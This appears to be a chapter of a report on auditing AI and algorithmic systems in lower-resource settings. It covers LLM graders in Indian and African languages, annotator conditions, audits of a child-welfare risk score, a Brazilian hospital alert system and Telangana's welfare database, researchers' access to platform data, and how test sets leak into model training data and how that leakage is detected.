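*The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues, 2026) compared five models with human graders on 1,182 answers about health, money and daily life in eight Indian languages. On whether an answer met the task's requirements, which people can check, the correlation between models and human graders was 88 percent of the correlation between human graders. That figure fell to 66 percent on whether the answer contained made-up claims and 58 percent on whether the language was acceptable. On these two criteria, the models agreed with one another about as much as the human graders agreed with one another.

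Agreement between models is poor evidence that they are right, and adding more models to a panel may not help. In *The Linguistic Knowledge Benchmark* (2026), every pair of the three models agreed on the grades for at least 97.5 percent of short Kiswahili answers. Short answers about literacy are probably easy to grade, but only a comparison with grades from Kiswahili speakers could confirm that.

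Automated graders also judge the form of a text better than what it means to a native speaker. *Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?* (Uzor, Lemofouet and colleagues, 2026) found that they agreed with people about the quality of the language in Igbo answers but not about whether the cultural content was true. In *Cross-Lingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), a grader treated the English "they're still learning" as similar to the Swahili "ni utoto tu" ("it is just childishness"), but a native speaker judged the Swahili to be harsher. Using a larger model doesn't reliably fix this. *Are LLMs Ready to Replace Bangla Annotators?* (Hasan, Hasan and Sarkar, 2026) tested 17 older models on Bangla hate speech and found that the larger ones weren't consistently better.

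Other recent results are more favourable. In *M-GATE* (2026), the correlation between three models and three people was 0.78 for languages with little data and 0.80 for those with the most. In *Evaluating Ambient Clinical Scribes in India* (2026), GPT-5.1 sorted parts of medical conversations in English, Hindi and Telugu into categories. Its agreement with people was 0.80 to 0.85, compared with 0.68 to 0.72 between two people. But both studies compared the models with averaged human answers, which are easier to match than one person's because individual quirks partly cancel out. Mukherjee and colleagues found that averaging three people's scores raised the models' correlation on one criterion from 0.42 to 0.52. The studies show that good models can grade some tasks in these languages, but not that they grade better than a person.

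No standard correction will work, because model graders can be either too harsh or too generous. *AFRILANGTUTOR* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 mostly gave language lessons in ten African languages lower scores than native speakers did, whereas earlier research had found GPT-4 too generous. The sensible approach is to have native speakers grade a random sample in every language, so that the auditor can estimate the model's errors and adjust for them. *Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up* went further in its Indian health-chatbot test, relying mainly on 23 native speakers and using model grades as a supplement.

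### Annotators' pay and conditions

The people who write reference labels often work in conditions that discourage care. Suppose a transcriber earns 300 rupees for each hour of audio, and a rough transcript takes four hours while a faithful one takes six. Writing down every "umm" then cuts hourly pay from 75 rupees to 50. *The Consensus Trap* (2026), a review of research on annotation, concludes that choosing annotators for speed and price lowers quality. It also notes that volunteers are often more accurate than paid workers on specialised material, so higher pay alone does not produce better labels. Annotators also need time and a reason to care about the result.

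Fair pay matters whether or not it improves the labels, and rates vary widely. *GENDIS* paid annotators about $4.40 a day in India, $8.60 in Nigeria and $10.47 to $13.92 in Kenya. Tattle, an Indian organisation that builds datasets on online abuse, paid 1,200 rupees (about $13.50) an hour for a Hindi safety test, about ten times the industry rate according to *Can Data Work be Reparative?* (Chandhiramowuli, Wang and Taylor, 2026). Tattle's contributors included social workers, journalists and psychologists, and most told the researchers that they cared more about the project than the money. One former contributor declined to return because she wanted higher pay. The approach may be hard to expand, since Tattle expected funders to find it too expensive for larger datasets.

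Tattle also gave its contributors a say in the categories. They argued for changing "sex-related crimes" to "sexual violence", and in an earlier project they had added "profession" to the labels for slurs, because some insults demean sex work as a job. If low agreement often comes from categories that local people don't recognise, involving contributors this way could improve the labels more than another round of checking.

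Many annotators have much less say. *Mapping Data Labour Supply Chain in Africa* (2025) surveyed 81 data workers, most of them at the outsourcing company Sama. Among the Sama workers with contracts for six to eight hours a day, 46 percent reported working longer. These figures may not be typical, because most of the 81 were unemployed when they answered and people with grievances may have been more likely to take part.

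Hate speech can also harm the people who label it. Researchers interviewed for *Think Outside the Data* (2025) had often relied on undergraduates to label abuse and could not offer them mental-health support. Tattle limited exposure to one 90-minute workshop a week and paid for counselling. Such limits slow the work most in languages with few annotators, and *Language-Specific Gaps* warns that those languages may end up with the least-checked labels. If only three speakers are available, it is better to use a smaller sample and accept a wider margin of error than to have them read abuse for long hours.

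## Records from deployed systems and access to them

Auditors can sometimes check a system's predictions against outcome data, which records what actually happened, instead of annotators' labels. If a hospital uses software to predict which patients will die, for example, an auditor who obtains its records can compare the predictions with the deaths. Outcome data covers the people on whom an institution has used a system, whereas a test set covers people its makers chose and can exist before anyone uses the system.

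| Question | Local test set | Outcome data |
|---|---|---|
| Will the system work on people here, before launch? | Yes | No, because there are no outcomes yet |
| Does it work on people missing from official records? | Yes, if the test makers find them | No |
| Whom did it flag, and what did staff do next? | No | Yes |
| How often was it right in use? | Only as an estimate | Yes, for cases where somebody later learned the answer |
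| Did people end up better off? | No | Only by comparison with similar people it wasn't used on |

Outcome data can also be an unreliable source of correct answers, because agencies record what they noticed and decided, which may differ from what happened.

### A risk score for 3.9 million children

In 2019 and 2020, Eticas audited a system that scores children in a South American country so that local offices can find those whose rights are at risk. Galdon Clavell and Magaard describe the findings but, under a confidentiality agreement, don't name the country. The full report is also still unpublished, so outsiders can't check the findings. The auditors had broad access to data because the system's funder had asked for the audit. The model used 280 variables from seven official sources, including the census, school records and criminal records, and covered 3.9 million children. Every month,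 offices in pilot areas received a list of children whose scores were in the top 5 percent.

No register lists every child whose rights have been violated, so the system was trained to predict a proxy, entry into a protection programme that separates a child from the family. According to the auditors, this was the easiest of five candidates to predict, but not the closest to a violation of rights. Many mistreated children never enter such a programme because it is full, a judge decides against it or the agency never hears of them. If the model gives a low score to a mistreated child whom nobody has reported, that counts as a correct prediction in the records.

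The model's headline performance measure was an area under the curve of 0.94, which means that a randomly chosen child who later entered the programme had a 94 percent chance of scoring higher than a randomly chosen child who didn't. Guessing would give 50 percent. The measure doesn't depend on the threshold offices set for an alert. At the threshold they used, the model detected 73 percent of the children who entered the programme.

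Neither figure tells a caseworker how many alerts are right. That depends on the base rate, which was about three children in 1,000. Among 100,000 children:

- children who enter the programme = 300
- alerts = 5 percent of 100,000 = 5,000
- correct alerts = 73 percent of 300 = 219
- missed children = 300 − 219 = 81
- share of alerts that are correct = 219 ÷ 5,000 = about 4 percent

The other 4,781 alerts are wrong. Still, a random list of 5,000 children would include only 15 who enter the programme, so the model does almost 15 times better than chance. Whether that is good enough depends on what an alert leads to. Offering childcare to a family that doesn't need it does little harm, but investigating one may do a lot. The 0.94 is an area under the curve, which doesn't change with the base rate. That is its weakness, and it also means Galdon Clavell and Magaard are not quite right that the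 rarity of the event inflates the figure.

The developers had excluded children aged 16 and 17, and children without information about their parents, from both training and testing, but the system still scored them every month. The 0.94 and the 73 percent therefore do not cover either group.

Many migrant children had no national identity number and were probably missing from the registries. Among the children in the data, citizens were 1.62 times as likely as foreigners to get a high-risk prediction. Foreign children may really have been at lower risk, or the agency may rarely have reached them and the model may have learned that pattern. Outcome data can't settle this, because a child missing from all the registries has no score, and a child the agency never reached counts as one who didn't need the programme, whatever happened at home. An auditor would have to survey migrant families or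 ask schools and clinics.

The developers had also deliberately left indigenous status out of the model, but indigenous children still got high-risk predictions about 28 percent more often than others. Other variables can carry much of the same information. For example, if indigenous families mostly live in a few poor districts, a district's income partly indicates who is indigenous. The auditors did find that predicted risk rose as local income fell. They recommended recording indigenous and migrant status for evaluation only, to monitor the gap.

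These comparisons show how often the model flagged each group, not how often it was wrong. Indigenous children may also have entered the programme more often, whether because of poverty or because the agency treated their families more harshly. To separate these explanations, an auditor would need each group's detection rate and share of correct alerts, along with evidence about the agency's own decisions. Those decisions may also feed back into the model. Children with a relative who had been through the agency were almost nine times as likely to get a high-risk prediction. If an alert leads to a visit that causes a separation, the alert will look correct in later records.

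### Robot Laura in Brazil

Robot Laura is software that warns hospital staff when a patient seems likely to deteriorate. By 2021 it had processed more than 8.6 million patient visits at 40 Brazilian hospitals and clinics. Eticas audited it with 2,874 records that the developer supplied from one hospital in southern Brazil. The Inter-American Development Bank's *Robô Laura* (2021) gives the full counts, including these for the youngest adults:

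| Patients aged 18 to 39 | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 143 | 217 |
| Deaths | 20 (14.0%) | 12 (5.5%) |
| Alerts | 28 | 28 |
| Alerts followed by death | 19 | 11 |
| Precision (share of alerts followed by death) | 67.9% | 39.3% |
| Survivors with an alert | 9 of 123 (7.3%) | 17 of 205 (8.3%) |
| Deaths without an alert | 1 | 1 |

Low precision for young women means that many of their alerts were false, which would suggest that the system overestimates their risk. The auditors instead took the gap in precision as a sign that the system often underestimates young women's risk, and recommended warning hospitals about underestimation. Most of the gap arises because young women died much less often than the men. If the system had the same detection and false-alarm rates for women as for men, its precision for women would still have been only about 43 percent.

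Deaths without an alert are better evidence of underestimated risk, but there was only one for each sex in this age group. Among patients aged 40 to 59, the system missed four of 52 deaths among women and two of 60 among men. This difference is worth checking with more data. By the sample-size formula given earlier, distinguishing a 5 percent miss rate from a 10 percent one takes about 430 deaths in each group.

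Records from a system in use can also make a correct alert look like a false alarm. If an alert brings a doctor to a patient who would otherwise have died, and the patient recovers, the alert counts as false because the patient survived. The software therefore appears less accurate the better the staff respond. To find out whether patients benefit, a hospital could compare similar wards with and without the alerts. The bank's report cites a weaker comparison, of 60 patients treated before and after one hospital installed an earlier version of the software. The average time to attend to a patient fell from 305 to 280 minutes, but the time to an antibiotic prescription didn't change significantly.

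### Samagra Vedika in Telangana

Laura's developer took part in the audit voluntarily, according to the Inter-American Development Bank. Auditors had no such help with Samagra Vedika, which the Indian state of Telangana uses to check who qualifies for subsidised food, pensions and other benefits.

Samagra Vedika combines records from many government departments, and the same person's name and address may be spelled differently in each. Software from Posidex therefore performs entity resolution, or finding records that belong to the same person. Such software typically groups broadly similar records, scores the similarity of pairs within each group, and links the pairs that score above a threshold. If the threshold is too low, a labourer may be linked to a stranger's car and lose her rice ration. If it is too high, some car owners will keep rations they don't qualify for. Amnesty International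 (2024) points out that a government hoping to save money has a reason to prefer a threshold that is too low.

Amnesty's researchers spent 2023 trying to audit Samagra Vedika. Galdon Clavell and Magaard write that the organisation was denied access, but by Amnesty's own account, cost was also an obstacle. Officials had refused requests made under India's Right to Information Act for the source code and data, saying that the company had rights over them. The act allows disclosure of trade secrets when the public interest is great enough, but the officials didn't consider that. The researchers then planned to submit made-up records to EntityMatch, the general product on which Samagra Vedika is based, but the software cost too much. They could have made the records realistic, because other information requests had revealed the structure of the state's data.

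The test could have shown how readily EntityMatch confuses two people with similar names in the same village, but not Telangana's threshold, the mistakes in its databases or the number of people who lost food. A wrong match also need not lead to a wrong refusal. An Al Jazeera investigation supported by the Pulitzer Center found that officials could overrule the system if they gave reasons and evidence, but that some offices stood by the system even when applicants had evidence that it was wrong.

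In *AI Impact Summit failed to rein in destructive practices of governments* (2026), Amnesty International says it had documented how the system excludes thousands of people. Its 2024 report took the evidence of exclusion from Al Jazeera, so Amnesty's and Al Jazeera's findings are not independent.

Journalists investigating a similar database in the state of Haryana, which had marked living people as dead, had more success with information requests. *How to hold algorithms accountable in India* (Rebelo, 2025) reports that they filed nearly a hundred requests and obtained hundreds of thousands of names and addresses. They couldn't visit everyone, so they looked for people who also appeared in local news or court petitions. Those cases prove that the database contained errors, but they don't show how common the errors were. Visiting 400 people chosen at random from a list of refused applicants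 would show, to within about five percentage points, what share the state had wrongly refused.

### Wage records that anyone can download

India's rural employment programme guarantees each rural household 100 days of paid work a year and publishes its payment records online. Researchers and engineers at LibTech India, a civil-society organisation, write software to collect such records. Bheemarasetti, De and colleagues (2025) used records of 31.36 million wage payments from the financial year 2021–22 in *MGNREGA as a Technological Laboratory*. They chose one subdistrict at random from each district in ten states and downloaded all its payment records.

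By law, the national government has seven days to transfer wages after it receives a payment order. That year it processed the orders separately for Scheduled Castes, Scheduled Tribes and everyone else. It met the deadline for 47 percent of payments to Scheduled Castes, 42 percent of those to Scheduled Tribes and 33 percent of the rest. After the researchers adjusted for state, time of year and number of payments, the on-time rate for workers from the Scheduled Castes and Tribes was still about nine percentage points higher. People who had worked side by side were paid weeks apart, and news reports described tension between communities at worksites.

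The records also contradicted an official claim that payments are faster through Aadhaar, India's biometric identity system. The government met the deadline for 39 percent of Aadhaar payments and 36 percent of ordinary bank transfers, but the difference disappeared after the same adjustments.

This was payment software rather than AI, but auditors could use the method on any system with similar records. The researchers took the standard from the law, the right answers from the dates, and each worker's caste category from a public register. They needed no annotators or ministry permission. Problems with the government's servers prevented them from checking whether the caste gap closed after the government stopped separating payments, so their evidence that the gap existed is stronger than their evidence that the separation caused it.

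Even 31 million records can miss failures. If a worker's wages go to a stranger's account, the system records a successful payment. If officials wrongly delete a worker from the programme, there are no later payments to analyse.

### Data from users, and content moderation in Nepal

When a company won't release its records, its users may be able to supply some of their own. In data donation, people give auditors copies of what they saw or received, such as their social media feeds or account histories. Auditors can also survey users, as the journalist Varsha Bansal did when she investigated an Uber face check that was locking Indian drivers out of the app. Rebelo reports that Bansal gathered 300 responses in five cities and had 150 left after cleaning the data.

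Such a survey can show that a failure happens and how it harms people, but it will probably exaggerate how common the failure is. If 5 percent of drivers have been locked out, and they are five times as likely as other drivers to respond, about 21 percent of responses will report a lockout. An auditor can avoid this by recruiting drivers before anything goes wrong and following all of them. The company may still object. Zaccour, Binns and Rocher (2025) mention in *Access Denied* that the German organisation AlgorithmWatch stopped an investigation of Instagram under pressure from its owner, Meta.

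Open Knowledge Nepal faced the limits of user evidence when it studied how platforms remove posts in Nepal. Its account, the Pulitzer Center's *When Algorithms Decide* (2026), reports that TikTok removed about 9.12 million Nepali videos in 2025 and that automated detection accounted for more than 99 percent of removals. Meta publishes no figures for Nepal. The team collected the experiences of people who post online. Some had found out only from their own audience figures that a platform was hiding their posts, and a journalist had learned by trial and error which words to avoid.

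The 9.12 million figure doesn't separate mistaken removals from correct ones. If 1 percent were mistakes, TikTok wrongly removed about 91,000 videos, and if 10 percent were, about 912,000. To measure the error rate, speakers of Nepali, Maithili and Newari would have to review a random sample of the removed videos, which TikTok would have to provide. Complaints from users can't replace that sample. The team says its most persistent difficulty was working out whether research from other countries applied to Nepal, rather than getting access. But with an error rate for Nepal, it would have needed less foreign research.

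### What researchers outside Europe can obtain

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms and search engines to give researchers data. The Irish media regulator's *DSA Article 40 Data Access Frequently Asked Questions* (Coimisiún na Meán, 2025) describes two routes. Researchers can ask a platform directly for publicly accessible data, such as a library of public posts. For restricted data, a national regulator must vet the researchers before it passes their request to the platform.

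Universities anywhere in the world can apply for restricted data, according to Tech Policy Press' *Unpacking the EU's Digital Services Act Delegated Act on Data Access*, but the research has to be about systemic risks in the EU (European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency, *FAQs*, 2025). A researcher in Kathmandu could probably request data on how TikTok moderates Nepali-language videos for Nepalis living in Portugal, but not on how it moderates them in Nepal. If TikTok uses the same software in both countries, the Portuguese results would be a useful clue. The Digital Services Act covers only platforms and search engines, so researchers cannot use it to get records from a welfare system such as Samagra Vedika.

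For data about their own countries, researchers elsewhere mostly depend on what companies choose to offer. Most of them cannot afford X's prices, according to Tech Policy Press' *The World's Growing Information Black Box*. Meta requires approval from an ethics board, which universities have but most civil-society groups don't. Rose Marie Santini, who runs the NetLab research group in Rio de Janeiro, notes that Brazil has no comprehensive law on platform transparency.

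Researchers who gain access may find the data incomplete. *Auditing Meta and TikTok Research API Data Access under Article 40(12)* (2026) found that Meta's and TikTok's research tools left out up to about half of the platforms' content and up to about 83 percent of the contextual details. A library of public posts is also of little use for studying posts that a platform has taken down. Global Partners Digital (2026) adds that a law written for European concerns may not capture government censorship or governments' dealings with platforms, which are often the main worry elsewhere.

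### Synthetic data and safer ways to share

Operators often have good reason not to hand over records about patients or benefit claimants. One proposed solution is synthetic data, records that a program generates to resemble the real ones. Zaccour, Binns and Rocher, all at Oxford, tested whether an auditor could rely on it.

Researchers used data on 25,835 people released on parole in the US state of Georgia and 221,702 low-income people in New York. They trained one model to predict who would reoffend and another to predict who had public health insurance. For each model, they used 70 percent of the records for training and kept 30 percent for the audit, repeating this with 100 random splits. They measured the racial gap in the model's predictions on the real audit data and on synthetic copies from four different generators. The original gaps were small, so they also created extreme versions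 by reassigning people's race so that 95 percent of those with a positive prediction were in the disadvantaged group.

The synthetic data hid the gaps. In the extreme versions, fewer than 1 percent of estimates fell within the margin of error of the real result, and the published figures for the original versions are 8 percent or lower. Data from one generator, PrivBayes, indicated equal treatment whether the real gap was small or extreme. A generator has to reproduce many patterns at once, and it can lose the link between race and outcome, especially for small groups.

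The extreme gaps were artificial and both datasets were American, so the exact percentages may not apply to a Brazilian hospital. Better generators may exist by now. But an auditor with only synthetic data can't tell whether a generator has preserved the gap. The operator can check by measuring the gap in the real data, and it could then simply publish that result.

Plain counts worked much better. For each group, the operator releases the numbers of correct alerts, false alerts, missed cases and people correctly not flagged. Zaccour and colleagues cite the Dutch tax authority's fraud detector for childcare benefits. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights had only such counts, and its analysis served as evidence of indirect discrimination in legal proceedings against the government.

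An operator can protect individuals by adding a small random number to each count, a technique called differential privacy. The researchers found that this rarely misled an auditor unless the dataset was small or the random numbers were very large. At a setting they judged safe for samples of 1,000, each count changes by two on average. That makes little difference for a count of several hundred, but it would be significant for a count as small as the 11 correct alerts for young women in the Laura audit.

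Counts can't explain a gap, and they allow comparisons only between the groups that the operator chose. *Meaningful Data Access for Quantitative Algorithm Audits* (Zaccour, Binns and Rocher, 2025) therefore recommends publishing counts only as a minimum, and also giving auditors tools for analysing data remotely and secure access to complete individual records. Auditors need many of these records. In the parole example, the real gap was about seven percentage points, but more than 10 percent of samples of 1,000 people, and 25 percent of samples of 500, showed the wrong group at a disadvantage.

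### Whether auditors need a model's internals

The child-welfare audit partly supports Galdon Clavell and Magaard's view that outcomes matter more to auditors than a model's internal parameters. Anyone with the scores, the outcomes and each child's group could have calculated the 73 percent detection rate and the gap for indigenous children without looking inside the model.

Other findings in the same audit required more information. The auditors had to learn how the proxy was chosen and which children were missing from the training data, which they could do by asking the developers or reading their documents. They also found that the model gave great weight to some very rare facts, such as a mother's substance abuse, which appeared in 0.3 percent of the training data. For that they needed the model's coefficients, the internal parameters that set how much each variable counts.

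Coefficients are fairly easy to read in a simple statistical model, but most auditors would learn very little from the billions of parameters in a large language model. Permission to submit test cases is often more useful. An auditor can change one detail, such as the spelling of a name, and see whether the result changes. Auditors can also run these tests before a system launches.

An auditor who has only outcome data may not be able to tell what caused a failure. Suppose Telangana's records show that a family without a car lost its rations on the grounds that it owned one. The vehicle register may be wrong, the software may have matched the family to someone else, or an official may have ignored the family's evidence. The family shouldn't have to establish the cause to get its rations back, but the state needs to know it to prevent similar mistakes. An auditor could probably identify the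 cause from the vehicle record, the match score and the official's notes, without the source code.

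## Releasing test data without spoiling it or exposing people

An auditor who builds a test set has to decide who else may see it. If anyone can download it, other auditors can repeat the test and find mistakes in it. But developers can also train their systems on it, which spoils it as a test, and strangers can study the faces and voices of the people in it.

### How tests leak into training data

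Contamination can happen within a single project, as it did with the pregnancy predictions in Salta. With large language models, it also happens through the web. Developers train them on billions of pages, some of which contain published test questions and answers, and a model can memorise these even if nobody meant to cheat.

Leaked test data can hide the gap an audit is meant to find. Suppose a chatbot correctly answers 80 percent of health questions in English and 60 percent in Swahili. If it has memorised half of the Swahili test, it will score 80 percent on that test too (0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 60).

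Training a model on test data can greatly inflate its scores. The developers of Bloomz, a multilingual model, documented that they had trained it on FLORES, a public set of sentences translated into more than 200 languages. Tan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Flores Bloomz Wrong*, had it translate FLORES sentences into Tamil, Malayalam, Odia and five other languages. It scored between 40 and 90 on BLEU, a 100-point measure of overlap with a reference translation. When they gave it English sentences from two other Indian collections, its scores in Tamil, Malayalam and Odia were close to zero.

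Leaks also spread between languages. Tan and colleagues trained a Llama model on FLORES translations between English and ten other languages. Its scores then rose by up to 16 points on most of the pairs it had not trained on, such as German to Tamil, because it had memorised the Tamil sentences. In *Obscuring Data Contamination Through Translation*, Abbas, Shammaa and Awad (2026) trained four small models on Arabic translations of questions from MMLU, the American multiple-choice benchmark. One model's score on the English originals rose from 58 to 69 percent, and the others gained three to ten points. They trained the models on the test deliberately, so an accidental leak would probably have a smaller effect.

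One leak can also affect several tests. OLDI's *Related projects* lists a reading test, a topic-classification test and the speech test FLEURS as derivatives of FLORES.

### Detecting a leak

The most direct way to check whether a test has leaked into training data is to search the data for it. *Explaining and Mitigating Crosslingual Tokenizer Inequities* (2025) describes a search for the openings of more than 2,000 FLORES sentences in training data for 208 languages. For 72 percent of the languages, none appeared. Samoan was the extreme exception, with 7,155 occurrences. However, the compilers of that data had tried to exclude FLORES, and most developers don't let outsiders search their training data.

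Without the training data, an auditor has to infer a leak from how the model behaves. Some detectors look for text to which the model assigns unusually high probability. The one Abbas and colleagues tried did no better than chance on the MMLU questions, because it examined the English text and the models had memorised the Arabic. Other methods change the test and check whether the score falls. A model that does much better on the original wording than on paraphrases was probably trained on the original.

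Uppadhyay, Beniwal and colleagues (2026), in *The State and Fate of Multilingual, Contextual Evaluation in the NLP World*, applied the paraphrase method to nine multilingual datasets and seven recent models. They flagged possible leaks in 68 percent of model-language combinations on PAWS-X, an older test of whether two sentences mean the same thing. The figure was 46 percent on MGSM, a set of school mathematics problems, and 21 percent on its African version, AfriMGSM. On newer tests, including the Indian benchmark MILU, it was between 0 and 4 percent. Their threshold allows about 5 percent of clean combinations to be flagged by chance, so the newer tests show no sign of a leak.

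That result is less reassuring for languages with little text online, because the language model that wrote the paraphrases writes worse ones in those languages. Poor paraphrases can hide a leak. Uppadhyay and colleagues also tried a quiz in which a model must pick out the original question from altered copies. When they gave the models the same 100 questions under a different dataset name, recognition changed by 1 to 23 points. They conclude that neither method works equally well across languages.

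Another option is to change the names in a sentence. Replacing every name of a person, place or organisation lowered Bloomz's BLEU scores by 10 to 20 points. But the uncontaminated Llama model also lost about 10, because Tan and colleagues still compared its output with the old translations, which contained the old names. *Cultivar* (Chen, Dutta Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by rewriting both the sentences and the reference translations for 27 combinations of language and place. Scores for most of the 32 models tested changed by no more than two points, but two models' scores fell by more than eight. These two may have been tuned to FLORES, though a lower score doesn't prove that they memorised it.

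Earlier studies had flagged all seven models they checked on FLORES for contamination, while the paraphrase method flagged only 1 percent of combinations. The most likely explanation is that many models have seen some of the sentences but few have memorised enough to change their scores much. Uppadhyay and colleagues found no contamination analysis in 20 of the 23 recent model releases they examined, so auditors can't count on developers to check for it and are safest using a test that the developer could not have seen.

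### Four ways to release a test

The choice of release usually falls to the data steward, the person or body that decides who may use a dataset and on what terms. There are four common arrangements:

| Arrangement | Who can check the audit | Who can cheat | Who bears the cost | If the host closes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full release | Anyone | Any developer, even by accident | The host, for storage | Copies elsewhere survive |
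| Gated download | Anyone the steward approves | Approved users who break the terms | The steward, who reviews requests | Users keep copies but may have no right to share them |
| Hidden test with a scoring server | Mainly the steward | The steward, and anyone who records the questions | The steward, who runs the server and every test | Nobody can repeat the audit |
| Public sample plus private remainder | Anyone for the sample, the steward for the rest | Any developer on the sample | The steward, who maintains both parts | The sample survives, and the rest may be lost |

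A gate can be as simple as a login and a page of conditions. *Tailoring MT to Audience and Intent*, a translation dataset, uses one to keep web crawlers out. This prevents most accidental leaks, but it won't stop an approved user from posting the file elsewhere.

A scoring server accepts a system or its answers and returns only a score. This protects the questions best when the steward can run the system on the steward's own computers. Most commercial systems run on the vendor's computers, so the steward has to send the vendor every question. The vendor could store them unless a contract forbids it and the vendor complies. Outsiders also have to trust reference labels they cannot see. If the steward's transcribers had "corrected" a rural accent, outsiders would find that very hard to discover.

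*Swivuriso* (Marivate, Olaleye and colleagues, 2025) uses the mixed arrangement for 3,000 hours of speech in seven South African languages. It publishes most of the recordings and keeps 5 percent as a private test. No speaker appears in more than one part, so a system can't do well on the test merely because it was trained on the same voices. But going by the published speaker counts, the private test has only about six speakers each for Tshivenda and isiNdebele, far too few to compare men with women or one district with another.

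The mixed arrangement also lets an auditor check for contamination, because a system that has memorised the public sample will do worse on the private remainder. The two parts must be equally hard, and both must be large. By the sample-size formula given earlier, an auditor needs about 350 questions in each part to reliably tell a score of 70 percent from one of 60 percent.

For a single audit, it is usually best to test first and release the data afterwards. Before the test, the auditor can publish a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from the data file that would change if anyone altered a single character. Once the file is released, anyone can recalculate the hash and confirm that the auditor didn't change the questions after seeing the results. The next audit will then need some new questions. A regulator that plans to test the same chatbot every year should keep some questions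 private and replace part of that private set each time.

### Documentation and versions

A second auditor also needs to know what is in the file. The usual documentation is a datasheet, in which a dataset's makers answer standard questions about it. *Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) Datasheet* (Hutiri and Hoag, 2025) begins with why Sony created its set of photographs and what gap it was meant to fill. For an audit, the most important answers concern the sampling frame, the date of collection, the instructions to annotators, each annotator's original labels and the uses contributors agreed to. These answers are often missing. Of the 51 multilingual benchmarks that Uppadhyay and colleagues reviewed, only eight described their annotators' backgrounds, and 17 disclosed annotators' pay.

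Datasets also change. Native speakers have corrected the FLORES sentences in Hausa, Northern Sotho, Xitsonga and isiZulu, according to Marivate and colleagues. If a new version corrects 3 percent of the reference labels, the same system's score can change by up to three points. Audit reports should therefore give the version number, and hosts should keep old versions available.

File formats also become outdated. In September 2026, the Linguistic Data Consortium, an American organisation that distributes language datasets, reissued a collection of 120 Mandarin phone calls from the 1990s. According to its *LDC September 2026 Newsletter* (2026), the consortium converted the audio from an old speech format to FLAC, which ordinary software can open, revised the transcripts, and removed the original division into training and test recordings. The new edition is easier to use, but an auditor who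 wants to repeat an old result will need the original transcripts and division.

Shared formats let an auditor run two datasets with one program, as long as both give each item a permanent number and store labels in the same columns. Swivuriso is on GitHub, Hugging Face and Zenodo, which are unlikely to all close at once, and the Zenodo copy has a permanent identifier that a report can cite. But if a speaker later withdraws consent, the team has to change three public copies and cannot recall those already downloaded.

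### Mozilla Data Collective

Mozilla Data Collective is a hosting platform that lets uploaders decide who may use their datasets. Mozilla, the non-profit organisation behind the Firefox browser, formally launched it in November 2025. Axios' *Mozilla establishes AI data-sharing collective* (2025) reports that the platform started with more than 30,000 hours of Mozilla's own voice recordings, from over a million people. According to the Mozilla Foundation (2026), by May 2026 it had become a separate British company and had more than 600 datasets from over 190 organisations, in more than 300 languages. The datasets include oral histories in Mada, a language of Cameroon.

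On Mozilla Data Collective, uploaders choose their own licence and can require people to request access and explain what they want the data for, so the platform is mainly a form of gated download. Its *Terms of Use* (2025) require users to open an account and forbid them to identify contributors or, unless the licence allows it, to host copies elsewhere. These terms and the uploader terms date from before the platform became a British company, so newer versions may have replaced them.

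For an auditor, the rules have three drawbacks. Mozilla could close the platform at any time without notice, and the ban on copies would make closure more damaging. Mozilla Data Collective's *Data Provider Terms of Use* (2025) give the platform exclusive hosting rights unless the uploader opts out. An auditor should opt out and leave a second copy with a university archive. The platform doesn't promise to enforce an uploader's licence, so a small organisation in Yaoundé might have to pursue a foreign company on its own.

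The uploader terms also ban sharing personal data, or anything that could reasonably be used to create biometric identifiers, without written permission from Mozilla. Biometric identifiers are measurements of the body, such as a faceprint, that single out one person. A set of labelled faces would clearly need permission. The terms are less clear about speech. They list voice recordings among the things people may share, but software can identify a person from a recording.

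Since October 2025, the Mozilla Foundation has distributed these voice recordings only through the new platform, so download instructions in older audit reports may no longer work.

### Five concerns about auditing faces

Test data can harm people even if it never leaks into training. In *Saving Face* (2020), Raji, Gebru and colleagues, a team that included both makers of Gender Shades, set out five concerns about audits of face-analysis software. As an example, they built a set of photographs of 80 celebrities, with equal numbers of men and women and of darker- and lighter-skinned people, and ran it through services from Microsoft, Amazon and Clarifai in October 2019.

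Companies may fix only what an audit measures. After earlier audits exposed how Microsoft and Amazon classified gender, the accuracy gap between their best- and worst-served groups on that task shrank to half a percentage point or less. The gap was 19 points at Clarifai, which no one had publicly audited. But when Microsoft's and Amazon's services guessed age, a task the earlier audits hadn't covered, the gap was about 29 points. Raji and colleagues add that gender classification can harm transgender people even when it is accurate, so an audit that rewards accuracy may make a harmful product look acceptable.

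They also warn that people can learn little from test results about how a company built its system. Clarifai's celebrity recogniser correctly named 95 percent of the test celebrities, but of the celebrities on its list whose ethnicity they could find, 75 percent were White. A test of accuracy alone would have missed this imbalance.

The third concern is a conflict between privacy and representation. To include enough people from a small group, an auditor has to take a larger share of that group's photographs. A picture of a Black celebrity was about 11 times as likely to be chosen as one of a White celebrity, according to the paper's own counts of the source collection, although its text gives the figure as twice. Better representation can also aid surveillance. Raji and colleagues cite a startup's deal with Zimbabwe's government for access to millions of citizens' faces through street cameras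 and a national face database. Such data could make face recognition more accurate for Africans but also make Zimbabweans easier to track.

Group labels create a fourth problem, because people's experiences don't divide neatly into categories. The celebrity set was balanced by sex and skin colour, but the lighter-skinned women were 32 on average and the darker-skinned men 41, so a difference between those groups might be due to age.

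The last conflict is between transparency and overexposure. Publishing the test and naming the companies puts pressure on them, but it also helps them tune their products to the test. Some companies restrict public access to their products instead. After appearing in audits, IBM removed face recognition from its public service and Kairos put its own behind an expensive paywall. This made it harder for outsiders to test products that business customers might still have been using.

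### Consent and re-identification

Raji and colleagues could not realistically ask 80 celebrities for permission. They acknowledge that being a public figure does not mean agreeing to be in a face-recognition test, and that a right to opt out is of little use to people who don't know they are included.

Getting people's consent before collecting their images is possible but slow. Sony's FHIBE dataset contains more than 10,000 images of nearly 2,000 people, and Scimex's *New photo dataset aims to help spot AI biases responsibly* reports that participants were told about the risks before they consented. The project took over three years, according to the team's own account, *FHIBE*. Participants come from 81 countries or regions, an average of about 25 from each, so the dataset can't replace a local test set.

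Valid consent also has to be specific. A farmer who agrees to let a university test speech recognisers hasn't agreed to let a company clone her voice. The Swivuriso team had contributors sign contracts, stored their identities separately and published a statement against voice cloning, though the dataset's open licence permits any use. If contributors can withdraw, the steward should release a new numbered version without their recordings, so that other auditors know why the scores have changed.

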